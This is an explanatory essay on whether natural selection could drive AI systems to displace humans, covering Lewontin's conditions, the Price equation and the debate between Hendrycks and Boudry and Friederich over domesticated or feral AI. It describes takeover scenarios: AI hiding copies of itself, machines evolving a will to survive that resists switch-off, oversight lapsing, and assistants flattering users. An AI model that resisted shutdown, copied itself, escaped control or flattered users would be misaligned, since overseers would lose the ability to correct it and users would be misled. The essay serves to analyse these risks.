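# Could Robots Take Over the World? The "Survival of the Fittest" Argument and What Fitness Means for Machines

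## What the argument says and where it came from

The "survival of the fittest" argument about machines is the claim that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will outcompete humans, much as one species can outcompete another. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of it in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and AI researchers were still arguing over it in 2026. The worry behind it is common. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of American adults feared AI could threaten civilisation, as did 63% in a Politico poll in September 2026.

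Few people who repeat the argument spell it out. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Machines differ from one another.
2. People keep and copy the machines that do well and drop the rest, so later machines resemble the successful earlier ones.
3. After enough rounds of copying, machines surpass human beings at whatever matters for survival.
4. Machines that surpass human beings in this way displace them or rule them.

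"Whatever matters for survival" can mean bodies or minds, and the argument has a popular version for each. In the physical version, robots win because they are stronger than people, never tire and can be repaired with spare parts. This fear goes back to the steam engine, and Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates it with John Henry, the American folk hero who out-drilled a steam-powered machine and died of the strain. In the intellectual version, machines win because they think faster and know more. Hendrycks, a researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, estimates that microprocessors are a million to a billion times faster than human neurons. At the lower figure, a machine would do about 11 days' worth of thinking every second. This compares only hardware speeds, and Hendrycks grants that it applies to thought only if everything else is equal.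 But he has a good reason to care more about minds than muscles, since tigers and gorillas are far stronger than people and their survival now depends on what people decide.

The ending also comes in two forms. In fiction it is usually a revolt. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" (from the Czech *robota*, the labour of serfs), manufactured workers rise against their makers. The alternative is slow displacement, in which humans lose resources, work or influence to machines, with or without any hostile act. Hendrycks gives a hypothetical example. Companies at first check what their AI systems produce, but stop after months or years without a correction. Later they give the systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and firms that refuse lose business to firms that agree. Either route could end in a takeover, meaning that humans lose to machines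 the power to decide their own future.

### Natural selection and Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members differ, pass on their differences and are copied at different rates. *Natural Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from Darwin. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve, so they raise more pups, and the pups inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

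The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced this to three requirements. Biologists call them Lewontin's conditions, and Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, presented them as the logical skeleton of Darwin's theory:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ (some wolves have longer legs).
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in these differences (long-legged wolves have long-legged pups).
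- **Differential fitness:** some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (long-legged wolves raise more pups).

All three matter. If leg length depended only on what a wolf ate as a pup, the fast wolves would still leave more offspring, but the next generation would be no faster than the last. "Fitness" here is a technical term for the expected rate at which a variant is copied or kept in a given environment.

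Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. He also described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues got bare molecules to evolve. They mixed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes, so the mutant's share grew. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

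The Price equation puts the process in mathematical form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait such as leg length, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term measures how much offspring differ from their parents in the trait, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. The equation has no term for genes, and Hendrycks relies on this when he applies Darwinism to software. He gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread, rivals imitated it, and Internet Explorer died out.

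So natural selection can apply literally to machines, as it does to wolves, but meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to support the argument about robots. Lewontin noted that natural selection happens even without scarcity, as when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster. Suppose they start in equal numbers and divide every 20 and every 30 minutes. After five hours the faster strain makes up 97% of the population, but the slower one has still multiplied about a thousandfold, so only its share of the total has fallen. The faster strain can push the slower one out only if some resource runs short.

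The conditions do not guarantee change in any particular direction either. Lewontin later called them necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection, in a 1985 passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Philosophers have found exceptions to both claims. Some populations meet the conditions but settle into a stable mixture of variants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Others evolve because one variant breeds sooner, even though every variant leaves the same number of offspring on average. The second exception matters for machines because Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through generations far faster than people do.

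### "Survival of the fittest"

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as another name for natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, urged Darwin to adopt the phrase in a letter of 2 July 1866. Wallace wrote that readers kept supposing "natural selection" required an intelligent "chooser", and that Spencer's phrase did not imply one. Darwin replied on 5 July that it was an "excellent expression", though he complained that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. He added it to a chapter heading in the fifth edition of the *Origin*, published in 1869.

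The new phrase was also misunderstood. Spencer and Wallace meant the organisms best suited to their circumstances, but people often took "fittest" to mean strongest or healthiest, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*. In 1871 James Martineau read it as survival of the better, and Spencer had to defend the term. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that Hendrycks describes, shows that fitness can differ greatly from merit. It is neither strong nor clever, but it gets copied because it makes infected ants climb blades of grass, where grazing animals eat the ants and become the fluke's next hosts.

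Evolution has no built-in direction towards intelligence. Larger brains spread only where the animals that have them leave more descendants than their rivals, and bacteria have done well without brains for more than three billion years. Expecting machines to grow more intelligent therefore requires a reason specific to machines. Hendrycks's reason is that companies and armies compete and will adopt whichever systems work best. He is scathing about technologists who treat evolution as progress that people ought to welcome.

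Wallace wanted the chooser out of biology. With machines the chooser comes back, because engineers and customers really do decide which products to copy.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

The comparison between evolution and technology appeared within a year of Darwin's book. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces it to July 1860, when Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray imagined boats that could breed. Gray wrote that people would keep the best boats for each purpose and the intermediate forms would go extinct.

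Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, took the idea much further. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans would, over the ages, become the inferior race. He expected the decline to be comfortable, with people becoming to machines what dogs and horses are to people. Machines would treat humans kindly because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Butler also saw that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for animals. Even so, he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

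Commentators disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or to mock him, and Butler's own view of machines changed. In an 1865 article he treated them as extra limbs that improve the human species. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he feared that they were turning into parasites. Two of his contemporaries had similar ideas. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined machines that made slightly varying copies of themselves. The copies best at finding fuel would last longest, and he thought natural selection might give such machines sympathy and a moral character. In 1879 George Eliot had a narrator predict a planet of skilled machines, none of them conscious. People have therefore disagreed about what kind of character selection would produce in a machine for nearly as long as the argument has existed.

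The roboticist Hans Moravec revived the theme in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and cheerfully expected human genes to lose an evolutionary race against them. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was gloomier in *March of the Machines* (1997), where he called a machine takeover almost inevitable. He argued that money would drive automation and arms races would drive the autonomy of weapons. Machines might begin with no wish to rule, but any that modified themselves toward a "will to survive" would be harder to switch off, so they would be the ones still running. John Durant, reviewing the book for the *New Statesman*, replied that computers are expressions of human power and that people use them, not the other way round. The publisher's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen,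 and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years, a period that runs to 2047.

Warwick's point about the off-switch is already an argument from selection, since it explains how a trait could become common without anybody intending it. Hendrycks gave the whole argument this form. He argues that AI systems will meet each of Lewontin's conditions. They will vary in their goals and in their ability to plan. They will show heredity, which he calls "retention", because developers build new systems from old ones or imitate them. They will also differ in fitness, which he defines as the degree to which a system propagates. He concludes that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential systems will probably be selfish. His case that the conditions hold is strong, because they are easy to meet.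 His claim that selection will dominate is much weaker, because it depends on how much control people keep.

### Robots, AI agents and model weights

A robot is a machine with a body, which senses its surroundings and acts on them. An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It needs no body beyond the computer it runs on. Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model. They are set during training, and anyone with access to the file that stores them can copy it. The same weights can be used to run thousands of agents at once and, in principle, to control a robot too.

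The current debate is mostly about software, not the robots that people usually picture, mainly because software is easier to copy. Building another robot takes metal, motors and a factory, while adding another copy of a model takes storage and a computer powerful enough to run it. Hendrycks contrasts this with human reproduction, which takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing, and produces a child with only half of each parent's genes.

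Robot bodies have also improved more slowly than machine intelligence. The engineer Daniel Wolpert said in the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts* that computers could beat chess grandmasters, while no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old child. The interview is undated but took place in the years after IBM's Watson computer won a television quiz. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception that a takeover requires robots, because a sufficiently intelligent system on the internet could hide copies of itself, raise money and persuade people to act for it.

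### Where people disagree

Some critics try to explain the fear of robots instead of answering the argument. In the Cambridge interview, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson suggested that this fear has more to do with people's fear of each other than with the machines themselves. She may be right about where the fear comes from, but the reason people believe a claim about machines doesn't determine whether it is true.

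Hardly anyone denies that machines differ or that people copy the successful ones. It is less clear what makes a machine "successful". A program might spread because it is useful, because it merely seems useful, or because its owner cannot easily switch it off, and these would lead to very different machines. Much also depends on whether people keep choosing which systems to copy, as breeders do with cattle, or whether systems come to spread without anyone choosing them. Hendrycks expects selfish machines to result, but his critics doubt that selection by human customers would produce them.

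The argument also claims that machines will surpass people at what matters for survival. Butler observed that machines could not reproduce without human help. People dispute how far this still holds for programs, and for robots taken together with the factories that build them and the power stations that run them. A machine may not need to match human intelligence to be dangerous, since parasites harm their hosts without any intelligence.

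Lewontin's bacteria example casts doubt on the argument's last step, from fitter machines to displaced people. The slower strain was unharmed while there was plenty of broth. Whether people would also be unharmed depends on which resources they and the machines both need, how plentiful those resources are, and who controls them.

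## What "fitness" would mean for a machine

If fitness means an expected rate of copying, a machine variant's fitness is roughly the number of copies expected in the next round for each one that exists now, including any that stay in use. This number depends on the environment. A speech program small enough for a phone can be fitter than a far more accurate one that needs a data centre, if most people want speech programs on their phones. If phones later gain enough memory for the bigger program, it may become the fitter one, even though neither program has changed.

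### Is "the fittest survive" a tautology?

Opponents of natural selection have long called the phrase "survival of the fittest" empty. If "the fittest" are the organisms that leave the most offspring, then the phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". The definition that Hendrycks uses, degree of propagation, has the same problem because it makes the claim that the fittest AI systems will spread true by definition.

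One way to avoid this circularity is to define fitness without mentioning offspring. One organism would be fitter than another if its traits solved more of the "design problems" in its environment. But nobody can list these problems, and the only obvious way to weigh them is by their effect on the number of descendants, which makes the definition circular again. People who make the popular argument about robots also leave out offspring when they rank machines by strength or intelligence and call the top one the fittest.

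Most philosophers of biology prefer to treat fitness as a propensity, a tendency that a thing has because of its own features and its surroundings. Fragility is also a propensity. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and its fragility still explains why it breaks if someone drops it. Similarly, an animal can have a strong tendency to leave offspring but die childless through bad luck. Suppose someone uploads the same AI model under two names, and a popular newsletter links to one of them by chance. That one may get a hundred times the downloads, but the two have the same fitness because they are identical and were offered to the same public. On this account, "fitter variants tend to leave more copies" means that some feature of the variant makes copying more likely. People can look for that feature and find that they were wrong, so the claim isn't true by definition.

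It is harder to put a number on the propensity. The average number of offspring won't do, as an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon shows. One organism leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. But over any two years the steady line grows fourfold (2 × 2) and the erratic line only threefold (1 × 3), so after ten years there are 1,024 descendants of one and 243 of the other. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.) A later definition therefore uses the growth rate over the long run:

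F = exp( lim E[ln N(t)] / t )

Here N(t) is the number of descendants after t generations, E is the average over everything that might happen to them, and the limit is as t goes to infinity. The steady line has a fitness of 2 and the erratic line a fitness of √3, or about 1.73. A program that everyone installs one year and deletes the next could be less fit than one with regular users, even if its average were higher. The definition works only if the growth rate settles down in the long run, but the environment of AI systems (hardware, prices, laws, rival products) has been changing every few months.

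Fitness normally compares variants within one population, but Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will become "more fit than humans". His evidence is mostly about abilities, such as hardware speed, memory, and the capacity to learn and to work in large groups. Only his point about fast copying concerns fitness directly. Even then, a download count and a birth rate measure different things, and a high download count does not by itself lower anyone's birth rate. People and machines could still belong in one comparison if they affected each other's fitness. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* uses the same test to decide when a collection of things becomes a Darwinian population. Competition for electricity or income might meet that test, but a contest of abilities, such as a chess match, would not.

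### What gets copied

We have to decide what a copy is before we can count copies. Candidates for the unit of selection in biology include genes, organisms and groups, and there are at least five candidates for machines.

| Unit | What a copy is | Where new variants come from | What a copy inherits | What raises the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The same file on another computer | Further training; merging two models; rounding the numbers to save memory | Everything the model has learned | Usefulness, low running cost, a permissive licence |
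| Model family (successive versions under one name) | A new version | The developer's changes between versions | Name, data, methods and customers, though sometimes no weights | Income to pay for the next version |
| Training recipe (a model's design, data and training procedure) | Another training run that follows it | Experiments; imperfect imitation by rivals | The method, but not the resulting numbers | Good results for the money; publication or leaks |
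| Prompt or agent set-up (written instructions, with any tools and stored notes) | The same text and files in another system | Edits by users or by the agents themselves | The wording and tools | Ease of use; people who share it |
| Robot design (drawings, parts list and control software) | Another robot built to the design | Engineers' revisions | The design, but not wear or damage | Price, reliability, regulation |

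A model's weights are the closest thing it has to a gene, because a computer can copy them exactly. Those copies can be counted either as stored files or as running models. A free model sitting unused on a million hard drives has far more stored files than a company's best model, which may be kept in a few guarded files but run on thousands of machines at once. Running copies matter more for most purposes because only they do anything, but a stored file can still be started up years later.

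A recipe is to its weights roughly what genes are to a body. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of one recipe produce different weights with similar abilities. But people can also copy the weights directly, together with whatever later training has added to them, whereas in most animals changes to the body don't reach the eggs or sperm. Robots are more like animals in this respect, since a new robot does not inherit the old one's scratches, though it can inherit software that the old one's experience helped to train.

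A model family can continue even when a new version keeps none of the previous version's weights. The resemblance between the two versions then comes from the developer's data, code and staff. A brand's success is also easy to confuse with the success of the technology inside it. Microsoft's Edge browser competes with Google's Chrome, but Hendrycks points out that both use the same underlying technology. When someone switches from Chrome to Edge, Google loses a customer, but the number of copies of that technology doesn't fall.

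Prompts can change fastest, since a person can write a variant and test it within a minute. They depend on a model as a virus depends on a cell, and the same wording may produce different behaviour in another model. Robot designs change slowest, since testing a new variant usually means building it.

When a developer replaces an old model with a new one from an improved recipe, the recipe and the model family continue, but the old weights go out of service. "The machines that last will be the fittest" could therefore mean that particular models keep running, or that each model is soon replaced by a better one from the same recipe. The popular argument does not distinguish between these very different futures.

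### Do AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions?

Lewontin's conditions are variation, heredity and differential fitness, and Hendrycks considers each in turn. On variation, he expects many AI systems rather than one that suddenly outgrows the rest. His reasons are that abilities have been improving step by step and that buyers want different things. Individuals adapt a general model to their own needs, armies want systems for defence, and companies want systems that make money. He adds that a varied group of models tends to be more accurate than any one of them, so owners have a reason to keep several kinds.

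This is convincing, but a large number of copies does not imply much variation. A million identical copies of one model cannot evolve through selection among them, because it makes no difference which ones people keep. A thousand products that all run on the same few models may also differ less than you would expect from their names.

Hendrycks's condition for heredity is easy to meet. It holds "as long as there is some similarity" between one version and the next. One model can produce training data for the next, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses an older design and older data. AI may change beyond recognition in a year and still meet the condition, because each version can resemble the one just before it.

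Heredity requires that differences between models persist across generations, so that the successors of a flattering model flatter more than the successors of a blunt one. Similarity alone is not enough. Nearly all large language models share a basic design called the transformer, so any new model somewhat resembles any old one. If every developer retrained its models to the same standard of frankness, each generation would closely resemble the last, but differences in flattery would not persist.

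AI systems differ in how fast they spread. Hendrycks expects accuracy, efficiency, simplicity and usefulness to the customer to help, but he notes that merely appearing useful can help too. It is hard to tell which trait made a system spread. Internet Explorer, one of his examples, owed part of its success to Microsoft, which prevented users from removing it. Any peculiarity of that browser would have spread with it, even if users didn't care about it.

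An appendix to his paper addresses this with stricter conditions from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait will evolve by natural selection if members of the population vary in it, if the trait itself helps cause some of them to leave more information behind, and if copies retain the variation without a consistent bias in how they develop. Requiring the trait to be a cause also answers the charge of tautology, because spreading widely is no longer enough to show that a trait was selected.

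All five units can meet even the stricter conditions, though each has a weak point. Copying weights preserves their differences perfectly, but new differences appear only if somebody alters the weights. New variants of prompts are plentiful, but they may not have the same effects on a different model. A model family may have only one current member at a time, so selection has to act between rival families, of which there are few.

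Something can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection without being dangerous. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet them, including legal systems, languages, musical genres and car designs. He accepts that a musical genre such as jazz threatens nobody, but says AI systems differ because they can act for themselves and may be able to do without people and compete with them. Those are claims about what AI systems can do, and they need the same evidence with or without the argument from natural selection.

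### The Price equation and the flattering assistant

The conditions show whether selection can happen, but not how much it changes a population or what else is changing it at the same time. The Price equation, which the wolves' legs illustrated earlier, separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

This time z is how much an AI assistant flatters its users, on a scale from 0 to 1. w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the difference in flattery between an assistant and its copies. E and the bar both mean an average over the assistants.

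Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives this in a few lines. Let qᵢ be the present share of variant i, and let qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ be the share of the next population that comes from it. Let zᵢ′ be the average flattery of its copies. Then

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The sum containing (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) measures the effect of changes in the variants' shares, with each variant's flattery held fixed. It equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, the selection term. The sum containing (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) measures the effect of differences in flattery between each variant and its copies. It equals E(w Δz)/w̄, the transmission term, which includes every cause of change other than selection.

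Suppose there are three equally common assistants with flattery levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the average is 0.50. Users enjoy flattery, and the assistants leave 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 copies respectively. If the copies are exact, the calculation goes as follows:

- The average number of copies is w̄ = (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5)/3 ≈ 1.233.
- The average of w times z is (0.20 + 0.60 + 1.20)/3 ≈ 0.667.
- The covariance is 0.667 − (1.233 × 0.50) ≈ 0.05.
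- The selection term is 0.05/1.233 ≈ 0.04, and the transmission term is zero.

Average flattery rises from 0.50 to about 0.54 because the most flattering assistant has gone from 33% of the population to 41%, though no assistant has become more flattering.

Now suppose the developers also retrain every copy to flatter by 0.1 less. The selection term stays at +0.04 but the transmission term becomes −0.10, so the average falls to about 0.44, even though users still select for flattery as strongly as before. Flattery rises or falls depending on which has the larger effect, selection or human correction. Because the retraining consistently biases how the copies turn out, the case doesn't meet Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions, under which selection would have been sure to raise the average.

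Developers who can retrain only one of the three assistants should choose the most popular, because the transmission term is weighted by the number of copies. Reducing its copies' flattery by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.04, which cancels the effect of selection and keeps the average at 0.50. The same correction to the least popular assistant lowers the average by less than 0.03.

Selection can't raise average flattery above 0.8, the level of the most flattering assistant at the start, unless somebody or something produces a more flattering one. If nobody retrains anything and the copying rates stay the same, the average reaches about 0.76, close to that limit, after ten rounds.

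Retraining can also push in the same direction as selection. Hendrycks observes that when people try to reward a model for correct answers, they reward the answers they believe are correct, which can teach it to tell users what they want to hear. The transmission term would then be positive too, and both selection and retraining would increase flattery.

A trend alone therefore can't show whether selection caused it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrated this with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which every new singer learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs, and songs became simpler. In another, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious, and songs again became simpler.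 In the last version, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, so selection favoured complexity, but they forgot so much that songs still became simpler. The three graphs of average complexity looked almost identical. A rise in flattery among AI assistants would be just as hard to interpret, and blaming users for it would require separate evidence about which assistants they had picked and how developers had trained those assistants.

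Whether a change counts as selection or correction also depends on the unit. Suppose a company trains ten candidate versions of its next assistant, tests them all and keeps the one that flatters least. This is very strong selection among the candidates, but someone who counts only the assistants on the market will see one assistant replaced by a successor that flatters less, and will put the whole change in the transmission term. Frank explains that both are right because the equation can be applied again inside its own transmission term, to the members of each group. Biologists use the same step to study selection among groups and among the individuals within them.

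Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, in a book that Frank quotes, call the equation the equivalent of a tautology and warn that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, but replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more useful form. Both points apply to machines. The equation can divide a past change into its parts, but it cannot forecast the next one, because it contains nothing about what users will want next year or how hard developers will work to correct their models. Hendrycks's claim that the equation justifies the three conditions therefore supports applying evolutionary theory to AI, but not any prediction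 about what AI systems will become.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the features that make a case more or less typical. A typical case, such as a population of wolves, has plenty of variation, accurate copying and small changes that add up over many generations. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't vary, and empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. A model family that gains customers is rather like an empire, because it too grows without clearly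 reproducing.

One dimension is the fidelity of copying, which must be high enough to preserve improvements but not so perfect that nothing new arises. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of no more than about one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied in cells with a nucleus, including human cells. Computers routinely check a copied file against the original and copy it again if the two differ, so ordinary copying of weights produces practically no variants. Almost all the variation in AI systems comes from people who alter them, or from programs people have set up to do so.

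AI development can also take larger steps than natural selection. Natural selection usually builds complicated organs by accumulating small changes, each of which has to work well enough to survive, whereas AI developers can throw out a design and start again. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that nature sometimes takes large steps too, since a single mutation can produce an extra limb, but these are rare and usually harmful. A new AI design that works at the first attempt owes more to the engineers' knowledge than to the removal of failures. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model a little further, is closer to the biological pattern of small changes.

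AI lineages also mix. Wolves inherit their genes only from their parents, so the branches of their family tree stay separate. AI companies, however, copy ideas from rivals, and open-source developers share them freely. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford University made a model called Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Alpaca got its weights from Meta's model and much of its manner from OpenAI's. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled in this way.

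That is true of lineages but less true of traits. A company whose invention is copied within months gains little lasting advantage, so borrowing makes it harder to predict which line of models will win. But the invention spreads faster than it would if every rival had to discover it independently. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly. If flattery attracts customers, borrowing could spread it to every assistant on the market sooner than if each lineage developed it separately.

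The remaining dimension is whether variation is directed. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, whereas engineers choose which changes to try and have some idea of what those changes will do. Boudry and Friederich compare the development of aircraft, which relied partly on trial and error and partly on an understanding of aerodynamics. AI developers understand their products less well than aircraft designers do, so they rely more on trial and error, but they still don't change a model's weights at random and wait to see which versions sell. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not variation is directed, and whether or not anyone is guiding the selection, which Boudry and Friederich consider even more important.

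These differences make AI development a marginal case of natural selection. It meets the three conditions, but the variation is mostly deliberate, the steps can be very large, and useful traits spread freely between lineages. Expectations drawn from wolves or parasites therefore apply only in part. AI development can still be dangerous, because engineers can produce a dangerous machine without natural selection, on purpose or by mistake.

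The five units also fall in different parts of the space. Robot designs are probably the furthest from the typical case, because each revision is expensive and engineers plan it in advance. Prompts that circulate among users are much closer to it. People make small changes to them, pass on the ones that seem to work, and often don't know why one wording works better than another.

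## Who does the selecting: developers, markets or an open environment

Dogs descend from wolves, and both populations have met Lewontin's conditions since they separated. Dogs became tame because people chose which ones bred, but nobody did this with wolves, so they stayed wild. To predict what evolving machines will be like, we need to know who or what determines which machines get copied.

### Breeders and ecosystems

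In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper discusses AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution because their copies inherit variations, and it names two main ways they could be selected. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems get copied. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody chooses, and the systems that spread in an open environment survive. They consider the ecosystem scenario much more dangerous because experiments with very simple programs have repeatedly produced cheats and parasites.

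Selective breeding is already routine in AI development. Developers write several versions of a prompt or a model, score them on a test, keep the best and vary those again. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that computer scientists have used such "genetic algorithms" since the 1960s, and that they often beat deliberate design on problems with too many combinations to check. In Tierra, the standard example of a digital ecosystem, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Researchers kept the programs inside a sealed environment but didn't choose which ones survived.

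The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent experimental system, is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on fixing bugs and solving coding exercises. Agents that do well go into the archive and can become parents themselves. Because the agents write code, a better agent can also be better at improving agents. Müller and his co-authors see this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests, and the results largely determine which agents become parents.

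Boudry is right about who set the criterion. But no person looks at each agent and decides whether to keep it, as a dog breeder looks at each puppy. Control over selection has several parts, and people can give up one while keeping the others:

| Case | What decides success | Who or what makes the copies | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model on its own servers | The company's judgement, under pressure from customers and regulators | The company | The company |
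| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tests that researchers chose | The program | The researchers |
| A model with freely downloadable weights | The preferences of everyone who uses or adapts it | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, for all copies at once |
| Tierra | Whatever copies itself fastest in the available memory | The programs themselves | The researchers |
| Feral AI | Whatever spreads | The AI systems themselves | Perhaps nobody |

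"Feral AI" means AI whose copying humans no longer control, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. Most of the dispute is about how far today's systems are from the bottom row of the table.

### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are a long way from natural selection in an open environment. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, which is also where Darwin began. *On the Origin of Species* opens with breeders who deliberately pair animals to get the traits they want. Darwin then turns to owners who change a breed without meaning to, by keeping their favourite animals. He then asks how selection could work in nature, without an owner.

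Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI qualifies easily, according to Boudry and Friederich. People at OpenAI decided what to build, test and release when they developed GPT-5, which did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 had made of itself.

On this basis, Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks mainly for using "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only Lewontin's three conditions to show that AI systems evolve, but his conclusion that they will become selfish relies on what selection does when nobody is guiding it, which Boudry and Friederich call "blind" selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks says he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Many philosophers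 of biology would agree with him about the definition. Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, calls artificial selection just one type of natural selection.

But the difference matters a lot for predicting traits. Dogs vary in aggression and pass some of it on to their puppies, and owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, and many breeds have become gentle as a result. So Hendrycks needs another premise, about who does the selecting, to conclude from the three conditions that machines will be selfish.

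The criticism defeats that inference, but it does not show that AI will be gentle. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI systems for killing efficiently would be domesticating them in the technical sense.

### Does it matter if there are many breeders?

The PNAS article includes a reply to Boudry and Friederich. Boudry answered it in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, another version of the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. PNAS then printed a condensed version as the letter "Domesticated, not feral", with a short response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

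One of their objections is that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder in charge. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, customers and competitors all affect which versions spread. The three authors think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks similarly describes an ecosystem of many different machines and humans, in which each new model adds to the variation.

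Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always been decentralised. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of farmers and owners who wanted different things and often selected without thinking about it. He argues that this variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one dangerous type, just as dogs did not all become fighting dogs.

That is reassuring about the typical system but not about the worst one. If a thousand groups adapt a model and 999 of them want it to be docile, the remaining group can still produce a dangerous version. The damage from a bad dog breeder spreads only as fast as the dogs can have puppies, but thousands of groups can have a model file the same day someone publishes it. The number of groups adapting a model therefore matters more when anyone can download it than when it stays on a company's servers.

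Müller and his co-authors also point out that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour the versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that get past security filters. Boudry accepts this but denies that the selection is blind. He compares it to the tobacco industry, where people pursuing profit caused real harm by designing cigarettes to be addictive.

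Darwin's category of unconscious selection shows why the two sides can describe the same facts differently. Suppose a spammer tries a hundred AI-written messages and keeps the ones that get through the filters. This is breeding, because the spammer has a purpose. But the spammer may not know why those messages succeed, and the result may be much the same as if the messages had copied themselves unless a filter removed them. Human intentions change the outcome only if someone notices what is being selected and would reject some of it.

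### Breeding for intelligence

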